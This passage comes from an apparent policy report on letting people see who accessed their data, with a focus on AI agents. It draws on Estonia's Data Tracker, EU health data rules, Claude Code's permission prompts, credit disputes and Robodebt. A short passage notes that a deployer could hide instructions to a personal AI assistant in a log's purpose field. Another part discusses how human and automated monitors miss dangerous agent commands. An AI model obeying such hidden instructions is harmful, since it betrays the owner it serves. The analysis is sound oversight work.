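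The Tax and Customs Board and the bailiffs connected in time, but the police and the Internal Security Service did not. Daily Baltic's *Estonia suspends police agencies’ access to enforcement register* (2026), citing ERR, reports that on 22 October the ministry asked for the two agencies' access to be closed without delay. They cannot use the register in criminal proceedings until their software is ready.

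Few transparency rules have such a direct sanction. Losing access gives an agency a stronger reason to finish the software than a fine would, because a fine arrives long after the lookups and a large agency can treat it as a cost. A clinic could apply the same rule to its booking agent by having the patient database refuse the agent's login whenever the access log stops receiving entries. Staff would notice that the agent had stopped working and repair the log so that appointments could be filled again.

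It also has a drawback, because the police lost a fast way to trace and freeze money. The finance minister, Jürgen Ligi, similarly complained that the interruption at the Financial Intelligence Unit was too long and a disproportionate response to the Chancellor's concerns. The drawback would be more serious for a hospital, because an emergency department can't wait for a log to be restored. A rule of this kind therefore needs to let a named person override it and to require a log entry for the override.

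### What the view costs

In autumn 2023, the project team for Estonia's tracker asked the agencies that had joined between 2016 and 2022 how much work it had taken to connect. Justiits- ja Digiministeerium published their answers, which give unusually concrete figures.

| Agency or register | Outside developers | Own staff |
|---|---|---|
| Forest register | 100 hours (€6,000) | Not given |
| Unemployment Insurance Fund | Up to €4,000 | Not given |
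| Tax and Customs Board | 320 hours (about €17,500) | 500 hours |
| Centre of Registers and Information Systems | None given | 500 hours |
| Health Insurance Fund | 100 to 150 hours, both together | |
| Police and Border Guard Board | About 145 hours | 100 hours |

Most of the agencies said the work was neither complicated nor expensive. The police figure is for an earlier connection. The police missed their deadline in 2026, which suggests that a system handling criminal cases can be much harder to connect, presumably because it must determine which entries to withhold.

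The justice ministry also expects the tracker to reduce manual work once it is running. Whether the savings pay for the connection depends on how many written requests the tracker replaces. Suppose, for illustration, that a query through the tracker costs €0.30 and that answering a request by hand takes 12 to 36 minutes at €20 an hour, or €4 to €12. Each request replaced would then save €3.70 to €11.70, and the forest register would recover its €6,000 after about 510 to 1,620 requests. If the Tax and Customs Board's own staff cost the same per hour as its outside developers, it spent about €45,000 and would need roughly 3,800 to 12,200 requests to recover it.

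The calculation holds only if people would otherwise have sent a written request, and most wouldn't have. Checking the log is free for residents, so someone who would never have written may check it ten times. At €0.30 a check, 14 checks cost more than a cheap manual request, and 40 cost as much as an expensive one. The ministry expects people to check regularly, which helps oversight but makes a saving less likely.

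It also leaves out the questions people would ask about the entries they see. If an agency needed two to three working hours to look into each question, at the same €20 an hour, each would cost €40 to €60, which would cancel the savings from 3 to 16 replaced requests. People would have asked some of these questions after a manual answer too, but a standing view shows many more entries to many more people.

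Savings are therefore a weak reason to build a standing view. Improper lookups come to light through the follow-ups, so a tracker that produced none would cost little to run but be nearly useless. A small clinic that receives five access requests a year would never recover even €4,000. It would need to value detecting improper lookups for its own sake, or buy booking software whose supplier had built the view once for all its customers.

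### From 22 databases to 300

For its first nine years the tracker was mostly voluntary, and by November 2026 only 22 databases had connected. On 26 November the government approved a bill that would make it compulsory for more than 300. Tähismaa (2026), in *Andmejälgija muutub kõigile riigiasutustele kohustuslikuks*, reports that the last of them would have until the end of 2030, although the government expects most to join within a year. The police's difficulties make the later date look more realistic. If the remaining databases (about 280) each need between 100 and 820 hours of work, connecting them all would take between 28,000 and 230,000 hours.

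The bill still has to pass parliament. Sepp, Aas and colleagues (2026), in *Avaliku teabe seaduse ja teiste seaduste muutmise seaduse eelnõu seletuskiri*, its explanatory memorandum, say it needs a majority of all members because it also amends laws on court procedure. They justify compulsion on the grounds that people have no simple overview of who used their data and why, which reduces their trust in the state. An agency that wants an exception would have to justify it, and the Information System Authority, which runs much of the state's digital infrastructure, would check both the connections and the exceptions.

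Under the bill, the agency that made the query must send the entry to the tracker. The government argues, correctly, that this agency knows best which public task it was carrying out and whether a restriction applies. This was the problem with the enforcement register, where only the asking agency had the purpose on file. But it also leaves the entry to the body with the most to hide. The database that answered the query has its own record of it, as does the bank for an account inquiry. Comparing the number of these records with the number of tracker entries each month would reveal missing entries without anyone having to read them. The Information System Authority would be the natural body to do this.

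When a criminal case or another law requires secrecy, the entry for an investigator's query stays hidden until the restriction ends. Pakosta says that people will not learn of surveillance when it begins but will be notified once the proceedings are over. This is better than leaving such queries out for good, because an officer who abuses the exception knows that the entry will eventually appear. Residents would be able to see entries for three years. That period should start when the entry becomes visible, because if it ran from the date of the query, an entry from the start of a four-year investigation would expire before the resident could see it.

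The national statistics office objected on different grounds. It draws data from many registers, replaces people's identities with codes and then processes everything in bulk. The office argued that connecting it to the log could create thousands of entries that would mean nothing to the person reading them. This concern is reasonable, because a resident who has to scroll past thousands of harmless entries is less likely to notice one from a doctor she has never met.

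A general exemption for bulk processing would be a mistake, however, because it would cover the relatives' data in 2017, the land register searches in 2024, and an agent that opens 400 records in one run. The statistics office could instead produce one entry for each transfer of identifiable data, naming the statistic it was for. A public description, the same for everyone, could explain what the office does afterwards with the coded data. Similarly, the 60 rows that Lauri described could become a single line, "asked nine banks whether you hold an account", that opens to show the rest.

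Even if all 300 databases were connected, the tracker would not cover large parts of people's lives. Hackers once used a flaw in pharmacy software to steal the personal data of about 750,000 people, more than half of Estonia's population. The data was in a private pharmacy chain's systems, which the tracker did not cover. A thief who copies a state database through a security hole, bypassing the service that writes the log, might also leave no entry.

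### A similar right for health records across the EU

People elsewhere in the EU will get something similar for health data. Article 9 of the European Health Data Space Regulation, adopted in 2025, gives patients the right to see who has opened their electronic health records through the access services that health professionals use. This right will apply to patient summaries and prescriptions from March 2029, and to images, test results and discharge reports from March 2031.

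The information must be free and stay available for at least three years after each access. It must identify the healthcare provider or other individuals who accessed the data, the date and time, and the data accessed. Countries may restrict the right in exceptional circumstances, such as when disclosure would endanger a health professional. The article also mentions automatic notifications, so patients would not always have to remember to check.

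Compared with the Estonian entry, the required list adds which data was opened and leaves out the purpose. That is reasonable for the former patient, because "Hillside Clinic, consultation notes" is enough for someone who knows that no one at the clinic should be reading them. It is worse for a current patient, who could have compared the purpose with her own appointments. The list also doesn't require the entry to show whether a person or software opened the record. If the booking agent used the clinic's login, she couldn't tell its access from a staff member's.

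## Estimating how much people notice, and the cost of too many alerts

The Estonian cases show that residents sometimes catch an improper lookup, but not how often they miss one. Priisalu and Ottis (2017), in *Personal control of privacy and data*, describe residents' checks as a layer of detection beyond the state's internal monitoring, and say the checks led to some very public cases of officials caught prying. They don't count those cases, and nobody can count the improper lookups that everyone missed. Anyone planning an access log for an AI agent therefore has to estimate how many improper lookups people will catch and how many false alarms they will raise. False alarms matter because staff have to investigate a report to find out whether it is true.

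### From improper entries to reports

An improper entry leads to a report only if the person it concerns looks at her log, recognises the problem and tells someone. Suppose a share *a* of affected people look, a share *b* of those recognise the problem, and a share *c* of those report it. If *n* people are affected, the expected number of reports is *n* × *a* × *b* × *c*.

The larger of the two runs of searches in Estonia's land register had about 189,000 searches. This example treats each search as concerning a different person, and sets *a* at 1 percent and *b* and *c* at 5 percent each. All three rates are guesses. About 1,890 people would then look, about 95 of them would realise that something is wrong, and 4.7 would report it on average. If people act independently, the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − abc)ⁿ, or about 99 percent. A regulator that waited for three reports before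 acting would still get them about 85 percent of the time.

At the same rates, a single victim has a 0.0025 percent chance, or 1 in 40,000, of noticing and reporting. The 30 people whose records the booking agent opened by mistake together have a 0.075 percent chance of producing at least one report. The earlier figure of 79 percent for this group was based on each person having a 5 percent chance of completing all three steps, which is 2,000 times higher. At the lower rates, an incident has to affect about 28,000 people for a report to be more likely than not.

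The 99 percent also depends on people missing things for unrelated reasons, but often they share a reason. Suppose that in half of all incidents the deployer words the entries so badly that no reader can recognise the problem, and in the other half 10 percent of readers can. The average *b* is still 5 percent and the expected number of reports is still 4.7, but the chance of getting any report at all falls to about 50 percent, because nobody reports the badly worded half. Adding more victims doesn't help, since they all read the same entries. A broken login page or a missing translation would have the same effect. A shared cause can also make people more likely to notice a problem, as when a newspaper story sends thousands of people to their logs in the same week.

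Repeated wrongs against one person raise a similar problem. If a nurse opens her neighbour's record 20 times and the neighbour never opens her log, the neighbour misses all 20, so they don't count as 20 separate chances to notice.

### Twenty true reports among a thousand

Suppose a log gains 1,000,000 entries in a year, of which 100 are improper. Assume people report 20 percent of the improper entries and 0.1 percent of the proper ones. Staff then receive 20 true reports and about 1,000 false alarms. At 2.5 hours each, the 1,020 reports take 2,550 hours, about a year and a half of one person's work. Staff spend almost 130 hours for each improper entry found.

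The 20 percent rate is far higher than the rates in the first calculation, and a deployer would get it only from people who read their logs closely. If one-hundredth as many people looked, staff would spend about 26 hours a year on ten reports and would find an improper entry about once every five years. In both cases about 2 percent of the reports are true, because more attention increases true reports and false alarms in the same proportion. If clearer wording in the entries halved the false alarms, the work would fall to 1,300 hours and staff would still receive all 20 true reports.

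False alarms have some value, since someone who asks about a proper entry learns what happened to her data. But staff have to spend time answering them. Andmekaitse Inspektsioon, Estonia's data protection regulator, received a record number of complaints in 2025 while working under budget cuts. When reports arrive faster than staff can handle them, the true ones are delayed along with the rest. Staff who have just closed 50 false alarms may also read the next report less carefully, so alert fatigue can affect them as well as the public.

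### How many people look, and what they understand

In 2020, three years after Estonia's Data Tracker opened, 43 percent of people in the country did not know that the state let them check who had viewed their data. Another 24 percent knew but had never checked, so at most a third had ever done so. The figures come from a survey by the research firm Kantar Emor, cited in *Avaliku teenuse Andmejälgija kasutamise kogemused tervishoiuasutuse töötajate näitel* (Blumenfeldt, 2023).

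Someone who has looked at the tracker once may still not have seen a particular entry. If everyone in that third opened the tracker once a year and read back over the previous month, about 2.8 percent of people would see any given entry. This rate is only an illustration, because the survey doesn't show how often people look.

For her own study, Blumenfeldt asked six colleagues at an Estonian hospital to carry out six tasks in the tracker while thinking aloud, and then interviewed them. Only one had used it on the state portal before, after hearing about it on a course. All six found lookups they couldn't explain, for example by the ticketing company Ridango and by TEHIK, the state's health IT centre, even though most of them handled personal data every day and should have understood the entries more easily than most people. Some reread the tracker's front page for advice or looked for something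 to click on. One compared the TEHIK entries with the separate log in the national health portal. Most were not worried, because they trusted the state and felt they had nothing to hide.

The researcher's six colleagues are too few to give a national rate, but what confused them could confuse anyone who logs in to the health portal. The portal automatically checks the user's identity against the population register, and the resulting log entry can look as if an official looked her up out of curiosity. Statsenko (2025), a computer science student at the University of Tartu, had the same trouble with his own log. *State Registry Data Access Notifications for Estonian eID Holders* shows an entry in which the health IT centre retrieved his name from the population register at 10:37 in the evening, with no reason given. Many of his other entries carried labels such as "PERSONAL DATA BY PERSONAL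 CODE", which official guidance for the tracker gives as an example of what to avoid. The guidance's good example names the doctor who viewed a prescription and gives the prescription's number.

When log entries are vague, readers can't tell proper lookups from improper ones, so they will let improper ones pass, and anxious readers will also report proper ones.

### People who approve what agents do

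There is better data on people who check AI agents' actions as part of their work. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users accepted 97 percent of the requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests were probably for safe commands, so that figure alone doesn't prove that users were careless.

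In one experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were taking part in a coding study, but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. About 17 percent refused when the request came early in a session, but only about 5 percent did when it came after 50 or more others.

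Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17 to 5 percent comes from comparing different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers. They were also working in a test environment, where a mistake would not damage their own projects. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing the requests with an automated check, so it had a reason to make human review look bad. But the testers had some advantages over a patient. They were professionals, the danger was visible in the command itself, and they couldn't continue without answering, whereas a patient can swipe a notification away.

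She can also turn notifications off. 62 percent of Claude Code's users had at some point bypassed the permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. At the rate in the Michigan hospital records, a patient would get about 36 notifications a week and would have good reason to mute them.

Users rejected 39 percent of Claude's plans for whole jobs, compared with 3 percent of single commands. This suggests that they read the plans. It doesn't show that they spot more danger in them, because people often reject a plan when they would do the job another way.

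### Replacing guesses with borrowed rates

The third rate, *c*, has the least evidence. In the Swedish patient survey, about 58 percent of those who found an error or omission in their records did something about it. Estonians seem to write in about the tracker much less often. The population register's help desk received 64 questions about it in 2023 and 75 by mid-October 2024, although the register covers the whole population. Some people will have written instead to the organisation that looked them up.

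The table compares the guessed rates with the most hopeful ones that this evidence allows.

| | Guessed rates | Borrowed rates |
|---|---|---|
| Share who look (*a*) | 1% | 2.8%, from the Estonian survey and the assumption of one visit a year |
| Share of those who recognise the problem (*b*) | 5% | 13.6%, from Anthropic's testers |
| Share of those who report it (*c*) | 5% | 58%, from the Swedish patients |
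| Chance of a report from a single victim | 0.0025% | 0.22% |
| Chance of at least one report from 30 victims | 0.075% | 6% |
| Expected reports from 100,000 victims | 2.5 | About 220 |

The second run of searches in the land register provides a rough check. More than 100,000 searches led several people to contact the regulator, which is much closer to 2.5 than to 220. Others may have written to the searcher directly, and some people may have been searched for twice, but these would have to account for a great many missing reports. The guessed rates, taken together, therefore look more realistic for Estonia, though the check can't show which of the three is low.

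At the rates in either column, the 30 clinic patients have little protection. To do better, the clinic would have to improve all three rates. If notifications got half of the patients to look, a specific purpose let half of those recognise the mistake, and a simple form led 30 percent of those to report it, each patient would have a 7.5 percent chance of reporting the mistake, and the chance of at least one report from the 30 would be about 90 percent. The clinic could use these figures as targets, but the evidence doesn't show that any existing system reaches them.

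### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

People with the expertise and a strong motive to check a log may still not do so. For a year and a half, Cloudflare, which provides security and other services to many websites, overlooked improper entries about itself in a public log designed to reveal them.

A website proves its identity to browsers with a certificate issued by a certificate authority. In 2011 hackers broke into a Dutch authority, DigiNotar, and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. The industry responded with Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs in which the owner of a web address can look for certificates it never requested. Like the former patient, the owner knows what it authorised, which other readers of the logs can only guess.

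Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian certificate authority, Fina, issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1 without permission. Millions of devices use the Cloudflare service at that address to look up the numerical addresses of websites. Fina said it was running internal tests, and Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports no evidence that anyone misused the certificates. Fina cancelled some within minutes, but one from May 2025 remained valid until September.

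Cloudflare helps run the public logs and alerts its customers to suspicious certificates, yet it noticed none of the 12 certificates. On 1 September 2025 somebody posted on the Hacker News forum about a possible unauthorised certificate. Cloudflare's staff misjudged two direct reports over the next two days and began to investigate on 3 September, after a message to a public mailing list.

Cloudflare says it failed in three ways. First, its alert system didn't cover certificates for numerical addresses such as 1.1.1.1. Second, it hadn't built good enough filters, and it owns too many names for staff to keep up with reviewing certificates by hand. Third, it hadn't switched on alerts for all of its domains because they were so noisy. These gaps applied to all 12 certificates, so the later ones added almost nothing to the chance of detection. If each certificate had had an independent 30 percent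 chance of being noticed, the chance of missing all 12 would have been about 1 percent.

Strangers were able to help because anyone can read these logs. A patient's access log should not be public, so if the patient overlooks an entry, only the clinic and its auditors can still find it.

### Fewer alerts, and what each method loses

The Data Tracker sent no notifications when Statsenko wrote his thesis, so he built an Android app that checks it every five minutes. The state's login system ends each session after 12 hours, so users have to log in again at least twice a day. Some notifications in August concerned lookups from May. Few people remember three months later whether they saw a doctor on a particular day, so a late alert is much harder to judge.

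The app's own checks also create log entries. Statsenko filters these out by hiding lookups made under the user's own identity code, an option the state portal also offers. The filter removes a lot of noise, but it would also hide anything done with the user's login by someone else, such as a controlling partner or an AI agent acting in the user's name.

A monthly digest would replace 36 notifications a week with one message covering about 150 entries. It could start with organisations that had never opened the patient's record before. If she registered elsewhere two years ago, Hillside Clinic would then appear near the top, unless it had opened her record before. However, an agent could repeat its mistake for a month before anybody heard about it. This order would also put entries from a prying nurse at the patient's own hospital at the bottom, among the familiar names.

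Another option is to send alerts only for entries that no appointment, order or other record explains. If such records explained 94 percent of entries, as in the Michigan test, a patient would get about two alerts a week. In the log of 1,000,000 entries, about 60,000 proper ones would still trigger an alert. Assume that 30 of the 100 improper entries also match a record and so trigger no alert. With the same reporting rates as before, staff would receive 14 true reports and 60 false alarms, and would spend 185 hours on them instead of 2,550.

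That saving is probably overstated. A clinic would need stricter matching for an agent than the Michigan test used, so more entries would trigger alerts. People would also be more suspicious of an entry marked "no reason found". If they reported 1 percent of the proper ones, the false alarms would rise to 600 and the work to about 1,500 hours. The six lost reports would mostly concern people like the nurse whose neighbour really is a patient on her ward. The deployer also runs the matching, so it could reduce complaints by accepting weaker reasons.

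A personal AI assistant could read every entry without tiring and tell its owner about any that don't fit her life. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 89 percent of the same dangerous commands, and its success rate didn't fall in longer sessions. But anyone who understands a dangerous command can see that it is dangerous, while an entry such as "Hillside Clinic, consultation notes" is wrong only if the owner has no reason to have records there. To know that, the assistant would need her calendar, her messages and perhaps her medical history. Anthropic's experience suggests that such context matters. After the safety company Apollo Research attacked the check with synthetic examples, Anthropic improved it mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 percent.

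The assistant's owner would therefore have to share more of her data to protect it, unless the model ran on her own phone. Statsenko chose a phone app over a central server partly because a server would have made him one more holder of other people's data. Even a well-informed assistant might not know that the nurse in the log is the sister of the owner's ex-husband.

If most people used the same assistant, they would all miss the same problems. A deployer could learn which purposes the assistant accepts and word its entries accordingly, or hide instructions to the assistant in the purpose field. Because an assistant can read every entry, it could also send staff too many reports. If assistants reported 1 percent of the proper entries in the log of 1,000,000, staff would face 10,000 false alarms, which would take 25,000 hours to handle. The owner could approve each report before it goes out,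 but having to approve many drafts would bring back approval fatigue.

The most sensible arrangement for the clinic is probably to alert patients immediately about each unexplained entry, send them a monthly digest of the rest, and keep the full log open to them at all times. Limiting alerts to unexplained entries keeps the volume low, while the digest and full log give patients a chance to find improper reads that have an explanation. Each patient could then choose whether to use an assistant.

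### Planting harmless entries

A deployer can test the channel by adding false entries to people's access logs and counting how many people report them. Each entry should describe a read that never happened and that the person can recognise as impossible, such as a branch she has never visited viewing her appointment history. It should not name a real member of staff or hint at a diagnosis. Anthropic's experiment also avoided causing harm, because approving the dangerous request never ran anything dangerous.

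The deployer should use volunteers who have agreed to receive an unknown number of test entries during the year. Volunteers will probably check their logs more often than other people, so their results give an upper estimate of how much people notice. Planting entries in everyone's log would avoid that bias, but it would frighten people who had not agreed to it. It might also lead the public to dismiss a real intrusion as a test.

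If 1,000 volunteers each receive one planted entry and 50 report it, the true reporting rate is probably between 3.7 and 6.4 percent. If nobody reports one, the rate could be as high as 0.3 percent. The single-victim chance is below 0.3 percent in both columns of the earlier table, so a test of this size can't reliably separate the guessed rates from the borrowed ones. Measuring the steps separately is more informative. The clinic can count how many volunteers opened their log while the entry was there, and afterwards ask those who did whether they had noticed anything odd. It should improve its notifications if few people opened the log, and the wording of the entries if few of those who opened it noticed anything.

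Planted entries also let a dishonest deployer explain away a real improper read as a test. To prevent this, a deployer can write the list of planted entries in advance and deposit a hash of it with an outside body. Any entry not on the list then counts as real. The staff who handle reports shouldn't see the list, so that the test also covers how they handle a real report. After the test, the deployer should tell each volunteer which entry was false.

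A deployer that plants only easy cases will overestimate how much people notice. The planted entries should include hard ones, such as a read by a department that the person visited, but on a different day.

### Estimating the cases nobody found

Planted entries measure how people respond to invented cases. A deployer can estimate the number of real cases with capture-recapture, a method biologists developed to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If 40 percent of the second batch have marks, the first catch probably included about 40 percent of the fish in the lake.

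Suppose auditors find 40 improper reads, the public finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The auditors found 12 of the public's 30, or 40 percent. If they also found 40 percent of all cases, the total is about 100 (40 × 30 ÷ 12). The two groups found 58 different cases, so about 42 remain undiscovered. The estimate is rough because the overlap is only 12, and a standard calculation gives a range of about 65 to 130 for the total.

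Staff must remove false alarms before counting, or the total will include cases that never existed. Auditors and the public also have to work separately. If auditors look where the public has complained, the overlap between their findings grows and the estimate comes out too low.

Even when the two groups work separately, the estimate fails if they tend to find different kinds of case. Imagine 50 reads by prying staff and 50 cases in which an agent copied data elsewhere after a proper read. The public finds 28 of the first kind and 2 of the second, while the auditors find 4 of the first and 36 of the second. The totals are again 30 and 40, but only about 4 cases would appear on both lists, so the formula gives 300 cases when there are 100. This is a serious problem here because the main reason to involve affected people is that they notice different things from auditors.

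The opposite error, an estimate that is too low, occurs when both groups find the same easy cases. Its size can be measured in Anthropic's experiment, where the true number of dangerous commands is known to be 1,053. The testers caught 143 and the automated check caught 937, with 137 caught by both. The formula gives an estimate of 978, only 7 percent too low. But the two groups together caught 943 commands, so the estimate implies that they missed about 35, when they actually missed 110. A deployer that cares most about undiscovered cases could therefore underestimate them by a factor of three even when its estimate of the total is close.

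Estimating each kind of case separately removes much of the first error, if both groups can find some cases of that kind and their lists overlap by more than a tiny amount. Sorting cases by how conspicuous they are reduces the second error. Neither method helps with reads that no system recorded, because those can't appear on either list.

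## Handling reports and false reports, with lessons from credit disputes

Noticing an improper entry does little good unless somebody investigates it and fixes the cause. The United States has tried this on a huge scale with credit reports, which describe how people have repaid their debts. Three credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, collect this information from lenders and sell it to other lenders, landlords and employers. Since 1970 the Fair Credit Reporting Act has let people see what the bureaus hold about them and dispute it.

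These people often get a notice that prompts them to check their credit reports, but an access log doesn't come with one. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) told the Senate that when a company turns someone down for credit or a job because of a credit report, it must tell them so and explain that they can get a free copy and dispute any errors. The clinic's former patient lost nothing that she would be aware of, so nobody would send her such a notice.

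### One dispute, from claim to court

Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, had her ex-husband's $240,000 student loan on her credit report. It lowered her score by about 85 points and left her unable to get a house she needed, according to the news organisation ProPublica.

Under the Act, she can tell each bureau which item is wrong and attach documents. The bureau reduces her claim to a short code, such as "not his/hers", sometimes with a line of free text. It has five business days to send the dispute to the company that supplied the data, usually through an electronic system the bureaus share. The bureaus now also scan and forward people's documents, according to their trade association, the Consumer Data Industry Association (2022).

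The lender compares the dispute with its own records and replies. If it confirms the debt, the bureau usually leaves the item in place. The bureau normally has 30 days to finish, or 45 if the consumer sends more information in the meantime. It must delete or correct anything that is wrong or that it can't verify, and tell the consumer the result.

If she still disagrees, she can add a short statement to her file or complain to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator. The CFPB forwards complaints to the company, which has 15 days to respond, or 60 if it needs longer. She can also sue if the credit bureau or the lender failed to investigate her dispute reasonably. The National Consumer Law Center (2026), which represents low-income consumers, notes that a complaint to the CFPB does not give her this right to sue.

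Sheppard tried nearly all of this. She disputed the loan twice, then complained to the CFPB in June 2025. All three bureaus answered that they had verified the debt, and none addressed her documents. In December she sent another dispute by certified mail, with a letter in which the loan's account manager confirmed that she didn't owe the money. TransUnion replied by postcard that it did not believe the request came from her. She sued the three bureaus in January 2026. TransUnion would not discuss her case with ProPublica, but said it can't change a lender's information without sufficient documentation and clear instructions from the consumer.

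### How often the disputes succeed

The FTC tested the process in a study it sent to Congress in 2012. Researchers guided 1,001 people through their credit reports from the three bureaus, looking for errors that might matter to a lender. About 26 percent found at least one. They disputed these errors in the ordinary way, and the researchers compared their old and new reports. In all, 20 percent of participants got at least one report changed, and 13 percent saw their score change. About 5 percent moved into a better credit tier, which can mean a cheaper loan.

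More than three-quarters of the people who found a possible error therefore won some change. In the earlier example of a log with a million entries, only 2 percent of reports were true. The participants had expert help, though, and most people know whether they took out a loan. Winning a change doesn't prove that someone was right, because a bureau has to delete an item if the lender never answers. The study also didn't count errors that participants overlooked.

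In 2015, the FTC published a follow-up study of 121 participants whose disputes had not been resolved entirely in their favor. Of these, 37 accepted that the disputed information was correct. The other 84, nearly 70 percent, still believed at least one item was wrong, and half of those 84 planned to give up. The study could not establish who was right, but it shows that a falling number of disputes can mean people have stopped trying.

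The Consumer Data Industry Association says that 2.2 percent of the FTC's participants had errors that lowered their credit tier, less than half the FTC's figure. The 2.2 percent is probably a share of credit reports rather than people, and each participant had up to three reports. The association also cites a 2011 study in which 0.93 percent of credit reports led to a correction that raised the score by at least 25 points. A deployer could similarly make its agent look better by publishing improper reads as a share of all reads without saying how many people they affected.

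### Millions of complaints, and who records the outcome

The CFPB received about 352,400 complaints of all kinds in 2019 and 6,635,400 in 2025, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). Of the 2025 complaints, 88 percent concerned credit reports or similar records, such as background checks. Monthly complaints about credit reporting rose from about 70,000 in January 2023 to more than 460,000 in October 2025, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026).

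Companies closed 51 percent of the 2025 credit reporting complaints with only an explanation and 40 percent with "non-monetary relief", usually a change to the person's file. They returned about 10 percent without a substantive answer, and 0.02 percent ended in a payment.

Individual bureaus' relief rates differed widely. ProPublica found that Experian gave relief in nearly 20 percent of complaints in 2024 but in less than 1 percent in 2025. TransUnion's rate had roughly halved by October 2025, while Equifax's held up. Equifax had settled with the CFPB in January 2025 and agreed to reform how it handles disputes, just before a new administration froze much of the agency's work. ProPublica links the declines at the other two bureaus to weaker enforcement. TransUnion says it changed how it handles complaints from third parties.

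According to figures the CFPB published in June 2026, the three bureaus nevertheless closed 2.1 million complaints with non-monetary relief in 2025, up from 1.3 million in 2024. Both accounts can be true if Equifax's share of the total grew. But the CFPB also learned that companies had been defining "relief" differently, so some of the increase may come from how they labeled complaints. For an agent's log, it would be safer to measure the result in the system itself. If the clinic says it has fixed the agent's search, an auditor can check whether the next run still opens the records of people who aren't waiting.

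### Three failures that agents would repeat

In a credit dispute, the lender that supplied the disputed information usually decides whether it was wrong. The industry association attributes 88 percent of errors on credit reports to the companies that supply the data. Yet between January 2024 and June 2025, only Equifax recorded any errors by those companies in its responses to complaints, according to the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025). It is hard to believe the other two bureaus had none. The CFPB sued Experian in January 2025, and its director at the time accused the company of "sham investigations", as Dodd Frank Update reported. Experian denies this and says it investigates every dispute thoroughly.

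The booking agent's log could make a mistaken access look justified just as easily. If the clinic asked the software's supplier whether the agent had a reason to open record 2218, the supplier could check the log and truthfully answer that the record was in the search results. But a faulty search had put it there, so an investigator would also need the waiting list and the patient's own account.

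A complaint also loses detail during intake. In 2021 TransUnion had 171 workers responding to disputes over 38 million items, according to ProPublica. That is about 890 items per worker per working day, or roughly half a minute each. Software presumably handled many of them, and TransUnion says it has since hired more staff. The replies lose detail as well. The CFPB found that the bureaus had sent some nearly identical responses more than 1,000 times. A clinic's web form might offer "I don't recognise this organisation" and "My details are wrong". Neither fits the former patient, who does recognise the clinic. Staff who worked only from the category would miss the useful fact that she moved away two years ago.

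Correcting one record can also leave the cause of the problem in place. If a bureau deletes a debt but the lender's own file still contains it, the lender may send it again. To prevent this, the Act requires the lender to certify that the information is accurate before a bureau restores it, but the CFPB reports that people still complain of unfamiliar debts reappearing. The clinic would likewise leave the cause in place if it apologised to the former patient and blocked the agent from her record but didn't change the search.

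### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme affected hundreds of thousands of people. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used an automated calculation, with no AI involved, to find people it had supposedly overpaid in welfare benefits. The calculation spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had declared.

Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in six months of work and claimed benefits for the other six, when she earned nothing. The calculation would give her an income of A$1,000 every fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. The government then expected people in her position to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old.

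Many people noticed and complained because they had received a demand for money, and some won. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that reviewed welfare decisions, ruled in several cases that an average could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal and kept using averages for everyone else. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people could not easily learn of or rely on them. The government gave up the method in November 2019, when it was about to lose a test case in the Federal Court, and in 2020 it promised to refund about A$721 million on 470,000 debts. A royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023.

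In this case the affected people had found the fault, and an independent expert had agreed with them more than two years before the scheme ended. But nobody with the power to change the calculation was required to act on the finding. A channel for reports about agents therefore needs a rule that when a reviewer decides an agent's method was wrong, the deployer must re-examine the cases of everyone the agent treated the same way. It should also publish the decision without names.

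### False disputes and how to count them

Some people dispute debts they owe. Credit repair firms charge customers to have negative items removed from their credit reports, and some challenge every such item, whether or not it is accurate. One method is to overload the bureaus, because a bureau has to delete a debt that the lender can't confirm in time, even if the debt is real. The firms often use automated systems for this, according to an expert interviewed in National Mortgage News' *Experts weigh whether CFPB database tweaks help or hurt*.

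Another method is to claim identity theft. A bureau generally has four business days to block a disputed debt after it receives an identity theft report and proof of the requester's identity. Smith, who heads the Consumer Data Industry Association, writes that some firms and social media accounts coach people to describe accurately reported debts as fraud, a practice known as credit washing. Lenders may then lend to people who can't repay.

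Estimates of the abuse differ widely. Mullins, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, says that 95 to 98 percent of complaints about credit bureaus now come from credit repair organisations. An Equifax executive told Congress in 2021 that more than 65 percent appeared to be connected with them. The National Consumer Law Center counters that companies flagged only about 3 percent of credit reporting complaints in 2024 as possibly coming from an unauthorised third party. In 2025, companies returned about 8 percent of all the complaints they received from the CFPB for suspected fraud and about 1 percent because of an unauthorised third party. One credit bureau made more than 90 percent of the fraud returns, so the 8 percent figure may reflect that bureau's policy more than the actual rate of fraud.

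These figures measure different things. A customer may have authorised a credit repair firm's complaint, and the debt it disputes may be wrong. The low figures also miss firms that hide their involvement well. Learning how many complaints are false would require checking a random sample against the underlying debts, and none of these estimates is based on such a check.

Instead, the bureaus have often guessed whether a dispute was genuine from how it looked. Between 2019 and 2021 they discarded at least 13.8 million disputes without investigating them because they suspected that unauthorised third parties had sent them, according to a letter from a congressional subcommittee (Clyburn, 2022). The CFPB (2023) found that the bureaus had failed to review most of the complaints it examined, and it called such suspicions unsubstantiated. Sheppard's postcard suggests that even a genuine dispute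 can arouse this suspicion.

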